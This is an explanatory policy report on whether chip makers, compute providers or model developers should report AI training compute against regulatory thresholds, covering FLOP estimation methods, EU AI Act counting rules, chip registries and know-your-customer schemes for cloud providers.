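# Who should report AI training compute: chip makers, cloud providers or model developers

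## What chip makers, cloud providers and developers each know about a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP means a hundred million billion billion operations. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, place extra duties on developers (the organisations that train models) once a model's training compute passes a set amount, called a compute threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A government that sets a threshold needs someone to report which training runs have passed it. The firms that make and sell the chips, the firms that run the data centres, or the developers themselves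 could do this.

"Compute" can mean either hardware or the amount of work that hardware does. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the amount of work to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s (operations per second) the car's speed. A chip's data sheet gives only its peak speed. In training, chips average well below that peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips. The share of peak speed that a workload achieves is its utilisation. A chip maker can therefore state a chip's peak speed exactly without knowing how much work customers have done with it.

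Governments use training compute as a trigger for oversight largely because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. As training compute increases, errors also fall fairly smoothly and models become more capable, though less predictably. Runs large enough to trigger oversight cost millions of dollars, so universities and small firms stay below the threshold. But compute is a rough proxy for risk. Research cited in the law-journal article suggests that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, so increasingly capable models can be trained below a fixed threshold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) add in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that some narrow systems could be dangerous with little compute. The law-journal article recommends using thresholds only to select models for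 closer examination, with some mechanism for updating the number.

### The records along the supply chain

Nvidia dominates the design of data-centre GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip (a processor built for AI workloads). Google has its own chip, the TPU, which is co-designed by the chip company Broadcom and manufactured by Taiwan's TSMC, according to ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. A chip's designer knows how many of each type it has ordered and sold, who bought them and how fast each can run. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and it knows how many of each it has produced. Since TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, the records of a few companies come close to a full count of those that exist. Sastry and colleagues also think it would be very difficult for anyone to build an undeclared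 chip factory near the state of the art. However, these records are weak evidence about a training run because they don't cover how chips are used after they are sold.

The date a chip is sold can also be a poor guide to when it is first used. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates who owns the world's AI chips, works mainly from chip vendors' revenue. Vendors book that revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The assembler then has to build and ship the machines, and more weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data centre. The assembler knows which chips went into which machines and who took delivery, but its records would not normally cover later resale.

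The buyer of the chips may know no more about the training run than the seller does. Epoch AI describes a financing vehicle, AI XPV Platform, which borrows from investors led by Apollo-managed funds, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It draws the loans in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Its lenders should therefore have a fairly good record of when the racks arrived, but presumably no record of how Anthropic uses them.

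A data centre's owner can also be a different developer from the one using it. xAI, now part of SpaceX, intended its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis primarily for its own model, Grok. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over the whole facility, with roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of capacity, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Anthropic said it would use the capacity mainly to relieve usage limits for paying customers, Tom's Hardware reports in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. A regulator with only a list of owners would have named xAI instead of Anthropic, and one judging by the site's size might have inferred an enormous training run.

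The compute provider, the firm that runs AI chips for others or for itself, has much better records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes these records, based on providers' privacy policies, public data and conversations with large and small firms. For billing, providers record which hardware a customer requested and for how many hours. Cloud companies often charge by the chip-hour (one AI chip allocated for one hour). According to the paper, customers would find it highly difficult or impossible to alter these billing records, though they can fake much of the information about their identity. Providers also log power consumption and network traffic between machines to keep the service running well, and some log how busy each chip is. A customer could disguise those readings by changing how its job runs, but this would probably slow the job.

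The provider normally cannot inspect a job's code, data or training settings, because cloud services are designed to keep these from it. The chip doesn't help much either, since it receives only a sequence of extremely low-level instructions, as Sastry and colleagues point out. Providers can still make informed guesses. If tens of thousands of chips on a fast internal network work at a nearly constant rate for weeks and exchange little data with the internet, the job looks like large-scale training. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that providers could probably recognise this pattern and estimate the operations involved. But that estimate would be for a workload, while a compute threshold applies to a model. A developer may build one model from several workloads, or use one block of rented chips for several models in turn.

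The developer is the only party that knows which operations went into which model. It has the model's size, the amount of data, the logs of each run and a list of the runs it abandoned. Outsiders have no copy of those records, so they have little to check its report against. The developer's accounts may not show the figure for each model, either. On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company needs before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost. Of $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026, $2.38 billion went on serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took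 at least $5.93 billion. That sum combines final training runs with experiments and the staff's own use of Claude, so nobody could use it to work out the operations behind one model without a separate count for each run.

### Three quantities and one example

These records support three kinds of measurement. Upstream measurement counts AI chips as firms make, sell, move or install them, to determine how much capacity exists. Intermediate measurement records what a data centre or cloud provider supplies to each customer, in chip-hours, power and network traffic. Point-of-use measurement counts the operations used to train a particular model. Sastry and colleagues distinguish hardware capacity from a model's training compute, but they want regulators to use the two together, because a cluster's specifications can show whether it was capable of a training run that someone claims or denies.

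Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 32,500 Nvidia H100s at 40% utilisation. The H100, which Epoch AI uses as its standard for comparing other chips, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilisation it performs about 396 trillion FLOP/s, or roughly 3.1 × 10^21 operations over 90 days (7.8 million seconds). Ninety days is 2,160 hours, so the run would use about 70 million chip-hours. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts as the power consumption of an eight-chip H100 server, so the servers would draw about 41 megawatts, before networking, storage and cooling.

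| Who reports | What it could truthfully report | When the same report would also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker (upstream) | It delivered 32,500 H100s, with a combined peak speed of 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s | The chips are still in their crates |
| Compute provider (intermediate) | One customer had 32,500 H100s for 90 days, or 70 million chip-hours, and the servers drew about 41 megawatts | The customer trained two models at 5 × 10^25 FLOP each |
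| Developer (point of use) | 10^26 FLOP went into one named model | No other case, but outsiders have only the developer's word |

The provider can also calculate a ceiling. Running at peak speed for the whole 90 days, the chips could have carried out 2.5 × 10^26 operations, so the customer cannot have done more than that on them. (The chip maker could do the same calculation only if it knew that the chips were all in one place and how long they ran.) The actual total could be much lower, and the provider cannot tell from its invoice whether the run crossed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The invoice for 70 million chip-hours would be the same at 30% utilisation, which yields about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, as at 50%, which yields about 1.25 × 10^26.

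Readings of how busy the chips were would narrow that range a good deal. The provider still would not know whether all the operations went into one model, and the readings would cover only its own machines. If the developer had split the run evenly between two providers, each would have supplied about 35 million chip-hours and hosted 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training, half of a 10^26 threshold.

### Firms that hold more than one role

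Unlike the companies discussed so far, Google is a chip maker, cloud provider and model developer. It designs TPUs, owns them in very large numbers, rents some out through its cloud and trains the Gemini models on others. Epoch AI warns against treating Google's total as the compute available to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, because the company divides its chips between the laboratory, other internal uses such as search and advertising, and outside cloud customers. Google could in principle produce all three measurements for a Gemini run, but any discrepancy between them would arise within one company, with no outside customer to dispute the bill.

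Proposals to get information from providers try to cover this case. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggest that the term "compute provider" could include firms that use large computing capacity in-house, and that these firms could keep the same records as a cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues more firmly that an AI company should not escape the rules by calling its usage internal or by failing to name itself as a customer.

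Meta would be one such firm. It has no cloud division, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and it uses its large stock of chips for advertising and content recommendations as well as its AI models. Epoch AI notes that Meta has also signed deals to rent capacity from Google and from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI. xAI was for some time the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of the compute it used. Since merging with SpaceX, the combined company, SpaceXAI, has both developed models and rented compute to a competitor, Anthropic. In May, as Anthropic was moving into Colossus 1, Elon Musk said that the next Grok was in training at Colossus 2.

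OpenAI and Anthropic have rented almost all their compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's comes primarily from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Tom's Hardware reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had also committed to six gigawatts of capacity on chips from AMD, Nvidia's rival. Anthropic uses a wider range of suppliers, and says it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Its share prospectus adds AMD, and Tom's Hardware's list of suppliers from the prospectus includes Amazon, Google, Broadcom, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and the smaller cloud firms Nscale and Lambda. Each supplier can see only its own part of Anthropic's computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude and compete with it, so Anthropic's rivals hold some of the best outside records of its usage.

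The arrangement is already changing. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, against about $321.4 billion of signed leases that had yet to begin (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). But its prospectus also includes plans for data centres of its own (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Fortune). Under this plan, called Anthropic Direct, partners will supply the property and electricity and run the buildings day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity (UA.News, *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*). Anthropic already has its own software for distributing work across different makes of chip. If it uses that software in the new buildings, the operator would have the electricity readings, but probably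 only Anthropic would have the record of which chips worked on which job.

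## How training compute is counted

A developer can estimate training compute from the chips used (a hardware-based estimate) or from the model's size and the amount of data it processed (an architecture-based estimate). Both are simple multiplications. Agreeing on which operations to count is harder, because developers now use substantial compute outside the main training run, such as to generate data with another model.

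### Counting from the chips

The formula for a hardware-based estimate is:

Training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex that gives developers two methods for counting training compute under the AI Act, one of which is this formula. The annex applies it to an unnamed image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, an older chip than the H100. Each A100 has a peak speed of about 300 trillion FLOP/s, so at an assumed utilisation of 50% the total is about 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds up the results.

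A chip has several peak speeds, because it runs faster when it uses fewer bits for each number. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the speed. A compute provider that knew the chip-hours and utilisation but assumed the wrong number format could therefore misestimate training compute by a factor of about two.

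Utilisation is usually the least certain number in the formula. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models, and say that the largest training runs usually last two to four months. They also report that Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024. An outsider with only those facts could estimate that the run took between 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP (60 days at 20%) and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP (120 days at 60%). The range is six-fold, but all of it is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so even a rough estimate would show that the model had passed that threshold, though not whether it had reached 10^26 FLOP.

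The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, set out counting principles in a 2024 *Issue Brief*. The brief describes an even rougher version that multiplies chip-days by peak speed and leaves out utilisation. If true utilisation were 40%, the result would be two and a half times too high. That error is tolerable for a first check on whether a model is anywhere near a threshold, which is one of the uses the Forum intends.

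### Counting from the model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, chips use the parameters to process each token and predict the next one. In training, the chips then do a backward pass, calculating how to change each parameter to improve the prediction.

During the forward pass, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter for each token. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because the chip has to calculate two things for each parameter: how a change in it would alter the model's error, and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. Each of these again takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass adds four operations and the total is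 six:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If a developer freezes some parameters and trains the rest, the chip can skip the first of the two backward calculations for the frozen ones. Each frozen parameter then requires four operations per token instead of six.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, Meta's 16,384 H100s would have needed about 68 days, or 27 million chip-hours. Training runs usually take two to four months, so this estimate is consistent with the architecture-based figure.

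### Why the two estimates differ

Erben and colleagues used Epoch AI data to compare the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. That difference is small compared with the gap between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, but it could easily change whether a model close to a threshold falls above or below it.

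Some of the gap arises because hardware-based estimates tend to include work that the architecture-based formula leaves out, such as repeating calculations to save memory, testing a half-trained model and redoing work after a crash. Hardware failures alone seem to matter little. They occurred about every three hours during Llama 3's training, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that they reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

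One example in the European Commission's annex suggests how far estimates based on chip-hours and on model architecture can differ. A language model with one billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. The architecture-based formula would give the same result only if the model had been trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other model in the annex. The annex gives no token count for this model. The chips probably ran well below 50% utilisation, or some of the hours went on other work, such as running a larger model to help train this one.

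The two estimates can also agree because one was derived from the other. Developers often measure utilisation by counting the tokens the model processes per second, converting this into operations with the architecture-based formula, and dividing by the chips' peak speed. Putting that figure into the hardware-based formula multiplies it by the same chips and peak speed, which cancel out and leave 6 × parameters × tokens. If a developer calculated utilisation this way and submitted both estimates, the second would add almost nothing to the first. For an independent check, the utilisation figure would have to come from the chips' own readings, or at least the chip-hours from somebody else's records.

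Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates and the regulator to use their geometric mean (the square root of their product) to decide whether a model has passed the threshold. When the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is about 18% above the lower one. If a regulator relies mainly on one method, they prefer the hardware-based one, because it works for any training technique and reveals fewer trade secrets. The Frontier Model Forum calls the architecture-based method more precise and often preferable. The architecture-based method seems right for developers, who have all the information it requires, and the hardware-based method for regulators, who need a number that someone else can help confirm.

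### When six operations per parameter is wrong

The shortcut works for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many specialist sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so only the active parameters should go into the formula. For example, a model that has one trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Using the total number of parameters would give 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 20 times too high and well above the EU's threshold. For many image models, a count based on parameters alone is too low because they apply the same parameters repeatedly to different parts of a picture.

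The formula leaves out some of the computation that long texts require. In a transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, the chip compares each token with the tokens before it, so longer texts take more computation per token. In a standard transformer, the extra computation as a share of the formula's total is roughly the length of the text in tokens divided by 12 times the width of the model's layers (how many numbers represent each token). With a width of about 16,000, which is plausible for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, texts of 8,000 tokens would add about 4% and texts of 131,000 tokens would add about 68%.

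Erben and colleagues say that Llama was trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of training on texts of 131,000 tokens. Weighting the percentage increase in compute at each length by its share of training gives an overall increase of about 7% over the simple formula. Their detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, also about 7% more than the simple formula's 3.8 × 10^25. The simple formula will badly underestimate compute if developers start doing most of their training on very long texts.

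In a footnote, the European Commission sets a condition for using the simple formula, but the condition seems to contain an error. It compares one-twelfth of the text's length with the model's number of parameters, when it should use the width of the model's layers. One-twelfth of 131,000 tokens is about 11,000, and even the smallest model in the annex has 600 million parameters. Read literally, the condition would allow the simple formula for practically any language model, however long the texts.

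Compute is harder to count for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and a score for each attempt guides the changes to its parameters. Each attempt requires forward passes, which take about two operations per parameter for each token, whether or not the model learns from the attempt. If a model writes ten attempts for each one it learns from, generating them takes 20 operations per parameter for each token it learns from, and the learning takes six. A formula that counts only the learning would miss about three-quarters of the compute.

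Counting only the updates to a model can miss most of the compute used to train it. Erben and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11, so the updates made up roughly 0.2% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count the search as well, because the self-play games were useful only for training that system at that stage.

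Until recently, counting the later stages of training made little difference to a language model's total. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Later stages could be tiny. Erben and colleagues calculate that one stage of training Tülu 405B, which taught it to prefer better answers, used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total, and raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. But they also cite an estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training. Most developers do not publish the split, so it is hard to know how typical that share is of more recent models.

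### What the European Commission counts

The AI Act refers to "cumulative" training compute but does not list everything this covers. The European Commission gives much of the detail in its annex, which says developers should generally count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. For models below the systemic-risk level, which the Act presumes a model has reached above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission counts only the operations that directly contributed to changing the parameters. Developers must use the wider count to determine whether a model reaches that level, so in practice those close to 10^25 FLOP need both counts.

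The wider count includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model produced for use in training, unless the data are publicly accessible. It also covers generated data that the developer discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the forward passes for all 100. A developer that builds a model by combining or reusing the parameters of existing models must also count the compute used to train those models.

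The Commission lists several things that developers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible
- evaluations and other tests that do not improve the model
- research that helps only through what people learned from it, including failed experiments in generating data
- training the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a large model helps to train a smaller one
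- training auxiliary models, such as one that scores another model's answers
- recomputed activations, which are intermediate results that a chip calculates again instead of keeping them in memory

Some of these boundaries depend on how the developer describes its work. The compute used to generate the 90 samples it rejected from a successful batch counts, but the compute used to generate a whole batch in a failed experiment does not. An outside observer would see the same chips generating text in both cases. Because public data is exempt, a developer can also reduce a model's official training compute by publishing the data, without changing the model.

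The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. The Frontier Model Forum agrees, because it thinks a model's capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues support this by observing that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The rule may be harder to apply to experimental designs that replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for one such design, but they base this figure on the energy the operations use. Under the Commission's rule, an addition still counts as an operation, however little energy it uses.

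Developers may use any method, as long as they believe that their estimate is accurate to within 30%, and they must document their assumptions. The margin is there because compute is hard to estimate before training has finished. Near a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it can leave doubt about whether a model is above or below the threshold. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 could have used 1.04 × 10^25, and one that reports 1.4 × 10^25 could have used 9.8 × 10^24. The two methods also differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is more than the margin. Developers therefore have a reason to choose the method that gives the lower estimate, although they must still believe that estimate is accurate to within 30%.

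This matters more as more models approach the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

The counting rules do not seem to have changed either. The European Commission's page says the guidelines were published on July 18, 2025, and in late August 2026 it still listed the same documents. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, which might suggest a new version, but the law firm's dates are probably mistakes. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

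### Narrower and wider rules

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance covers less than the Commission's. It leaves out recomputed activations and discarded versions of a model, and it accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. If a developer joins several models and trains the result further, the Forum would count all of their compute together, but it would not do this for separate models that work side by side, such as a chatbot and its safety filter. The guidance has no rule for distillation or synthetic data, which may have mattered little in 2024 but are now among the techniques that developers rely on most.

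Erben and colleagues propose what they call an inclusive default. A developer would count any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material specific to the model's current state. This would include AlphaGo Zero's games against itself but not ordinary synthetic text, because another developer could use that text just as well. Their default is therefore less inclusive on synthetic data than the Commission's rule, and they acknowledge that the AI Act itself mentions synthetic data generation as part of training. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them.

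The largest disagreement may be over combined models. Erben and colleagues imagine a developer combining ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, arguing that combining models adds less capability than training one model with all that compute. They admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute, but they know of no evidence that anyone does. Under the Commission's rule, the developer would apparently have to add up all ten and report 10^26 FLOP.

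Some researchers would go further and count all compute upstream of the final system. A developer could not then lower its total by moving work into the parent model, or teacher. But the total could be a poor guide to the smaller model, the student. A model with one billion parameters and one trillion training tokens takes only 6 × 10^21 FLOP to train, yet with a large enough teacher it would count as a frontier model. Erben and colleagues also doubt that anyone can work out how much of a teacher's training is reflected in the quality of the data it produces.

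### One distilled model, four totals

Suppose a developer has a teacher model with 400 billion parameters that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher generates six trillion tokens of text, which takes another 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP at two operations per parameter for each token. The developer keeps the best three trillion tokens, publishes none of the text, and mixes the tokens it kept with 12 trillion from other sources. It then trains a student model with 70 billion parameters on the combined 15 trillion tokens, using 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

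| Counting rule | What goes into the student's total | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The student's own training, since the brief has no rule for the teacher's text | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Erben and colleagues | The student's own training, since others could reuse the text | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| European Commission | The student's own training and all six trillion tokens of text | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
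| All upstream compute | The above and the teacher's training | 4.7 × 10^25 | Yes |

Small changes to the method can reverse some of these answers. If the Commission counted only the text the developer kept, the total would be 8.7 × 10^24 and the student model would fall below the threshold. If the developer published the text, the total would drop to 6.3 × 10^24. The Commission's figure of 1.1 × 10^25 is also so close to the threshold that, with the permitted error of 30%, the true total could be on either side.

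The developer could instead run the teacher on all 15 trillion of the student's training tokens and train the student to imitate the teacher's predicted probabilities for each one. Running the teacher would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues say developers should count this kind of distillation, so under their method the student's total would rise to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

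The compute used to generate a student model's training text is harder to count when another company owns the teacher model. The student's developer may be buying the text over the internet without knowing how many parameters the teacher has or what chips it runs on. The developer knows how many tokens it bought but would have to guess how many operations produced them. The teacher's owner could calculate that number but might not know that the customer was using the text for training.

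### Who can observe what

Erben and colleagues think compute providers could help confirm a rough hardware-based estimate. An architecture-based estimate depends on details of the model and its data that developers may regard as secret. The table below leaves out chip makers, whose records stop at the sale.

One company may pre-train a model and another may fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For Llama 3.1 405B, one-third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The original developer may never hear about a modification, whatever its size.

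The table compares the Commission's counting rules with the records each actor would normally have. The entries for cloud providers assume that the work ran on their machines.

| Item | Does the Commission count it? | What the compute provider could observe | What the developer could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | A long, steady workload and its chip-hours, enough for a rough total | The parameters, tokens and logs for an exact count |
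| Fine-tuning | Yes | Chip-hours, but not which model the customer was changing | Its own fine-tuning, but not another company's |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, under the general rule | Chip-hours, though the model's attempts may look like ordinary use by customers | The attempts and the updates that followed |
| Synthetic data | Yes, including discarded data, unless the data are publicly accessible | Chip-hours spent generating text, but not what the text was for | All the operations if it ran the model itself, or only the tokens if it bought them |
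| Merged models | Yes, including the training of each component | The training of any component on its machines, but probably not the merger, which can take very little compute | The components it trained itself, but only published figures for the rest |
| Distillation | The student's training and private synthetic data, but not the teacher's training | Separate workloads, with nothing to show that one model taught the other | The student's training, and the teacher's if it owns both |

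## Arguments for placing the duty on each actor

The main argument for placing the duty on developers is that they know the most about their training runs. But they also have the most to gain from underreporting compute, and some work in countries where the government requiring the reports has no authority. The table compares the three actors on eight tests.

| Test | Chip makers | Compute providers | Developers |
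|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reporters | A handful | A few large firms and many small ones | Tens at the frontier, and probably rising |
| Knowledge of the training run | None beyond the chips that could have carried it out | Chip-hours and the likely type of workload | Everything |
| Incentive to misreport | Sales to buyers that a regulator might refuse | Business from customers who value secrecy | Escape from the duties that apply above a threshold |
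| Independence from the developer | High, except at firms like Google that do both | Varies, since some providers are developers or their close partners | None |
| Timing | Months before a run | From the signing of the contract | Before, during and after the run |
| Cost | Low for first sales, higher for tracking resales | Low for billing records, higher for checking identities | Low, since developers already keep the logs |
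| Confidentiality | Exposes customer lists | Exposes how much compute each customer uses | Exposes plans and possibly model sizes |
| Reach across borders | Wide, because a few countries make the chips that everyone uses | Covers foreign customers of domestic providers | Covers only developers subject to the country's laws |

Which tests matter most depends on what a government wants to find out. To apply duties to companies that mostly obey the law, it needs an accurate compute figure for each model, and only developers can supply one. If it suspects somebody of hiding a training run, it needs reports from firms independent of the suspect. Much of the disagreement between the main proposals seems to come from this difference in purpose.

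### Chip makers

The first argument for placing the duty on chip makers is that there are few of them. According to Sastry and colleagues, TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below in 2020 (fewer nanometres means a more advanced process), and Samsung had the rest. Only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet light machines that the most advanced factories need to print circuits.

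Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to use this concentration to catch forbidden training runs, even when a government with skilled hackers is trying to hide them. It relies on a chip registry, which would work as follows:

1. Inspectors count the chips at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. Inspectors could film the key machines continuously, an idea that Shavit takes from the oversight of nuclear fuel.
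2. They follow the silicon wafers to the plants that cut them into chips and package them. These plants are less concentrated, so the most recent holder is responsible for anything that goes missing.
3. When a chip reaches its final owner, the registry links its unique number to that owner. Owners report any chips that they resell or damage.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random and check them against the registry.

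Shavit thinks an international consortium would have to run the registry, because no country could monitor the whole supply chain alone.

Inspectors would also check what the sampled chips had been doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions, and inspectors would repeat parts of the recorded training to see whether it could have produced the snapshots. If a forbidden run used 10% of a company's chips, a random sample of 50 chips would include at least one from that run about 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9^50). But if the company had kept the chips used in that run out of the registry, no sample would include them.

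Shavit therefore asks chip makers for less than a report on training compute. Their records would stop developers from hiding chips, while the evidence about training would come from the chips and the developers' records. He also admits that nobody has a provably secure way to tell a genuine training record from a forged one.

Sastry and colleagues describe a simpler registry. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and auditors would look for chips that had gone to the wrong buyer. Inspectors might detect undeclared chip production from instruments on a factory's machines or from unexplained purchases of materials. The co-authors do not all endorse the idea, and they want governments to consider, before building a registry, how an oppressive regime might misuse it. They suggest exempting small purchases, which would protect individuals without losing much information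 about large training runs.

A regulator could use even a simple registry to identify which chip owners it could ignore. At its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 can perform about 10^22 operations in 120 days, which is at the long end for a training run. An owner with fewer than about 9,800 H100s could not reach 10^26 FLOP in that time without renting more. With 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, the limit would be about 4,900. The regulator could then question only larger owners and firms that rent chips.

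Sales records also give a government no way to intervene after the sale. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US Department of Commerce, points out that a cloud provider can shut off a customer's access at any time, but nobody can take back a chip if its buyer turns out to be dangerous. A registry of resales would track later owners, but seeing what they do with the chips would require changes to the chips, such as those needed for Shavit's snapshots.

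A registry would also start out missing many chips. In 2023, Shavit wrote that hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already been sold, many without the security features his proposal requires, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. Colossus 1 alone now has about 220,000 GPUs. Shavit argued that old chips become less important as new ones get faster. This is probably right over a decade or so, but each year without a registry adds more unregistered chips, and the newest of these will stay useful the longest.

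### Compute providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, by Egan and Heim, adapts the know-your-customer duty that banks already have. A compute provider would have to identify its largest customers before they could use enough compute to train a frontier model. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used for models like GPT-4, which were the most capable in 2023, and reviewing it regularly.

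The provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and convert them to operations. Warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold would give it time to check the customer. It would collect the names of the customer's directors and beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it), and ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to rent it to anyone else. A customer that reached the threshold without passing these checks would lose access.

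The provider would keep most of this information on record and report to the government only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Examples include companies on a US trade blacklist, those with unclear sources of funding and those asking for far more compute than the leading models use.

A strength of this proposal is that cloud providers hear about large training runs before they begin. Customers can't usually rent thousands of chips at short notice, and orders worth tens of millions of dollars normally involve negotiations with a sales team. Egan and Heim also expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, so few would be close enough to need watching.

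The customer's total would still be a poor estimate of any one model's training compute. In an appendix, Egan and Heim say that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as training the final version, because developers run experiments and make several attempts. If a customer had used 10^26 FLOP in total, its final model might have taken only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. The total is a good reason to ask questions, but using it to decide which models have passed a threshold would wrongly include many that have not.

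*Governing Through the Cloud* gives providers a wider role. They would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell them and, where necessary, cut customers off. The paper separates verifying from keeping records, which only involves storing information and handing it over when the law requires. Verifying demands much more of providers, because they have to compare that information with the customer's own account and follow up when the two don't match.

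For example, a developer that had used a large amount of compute might tell its provider that it had trained several small models rather than one large one. The provider would check whether the usage pattern fitted that explanation and could refer the case to the regulator if it did not. A provider could also refuse to start a large job until the developer proved it had notified the government. In both cases the developer reports first, and the paper presents its proposal as an addition to rules for developers.

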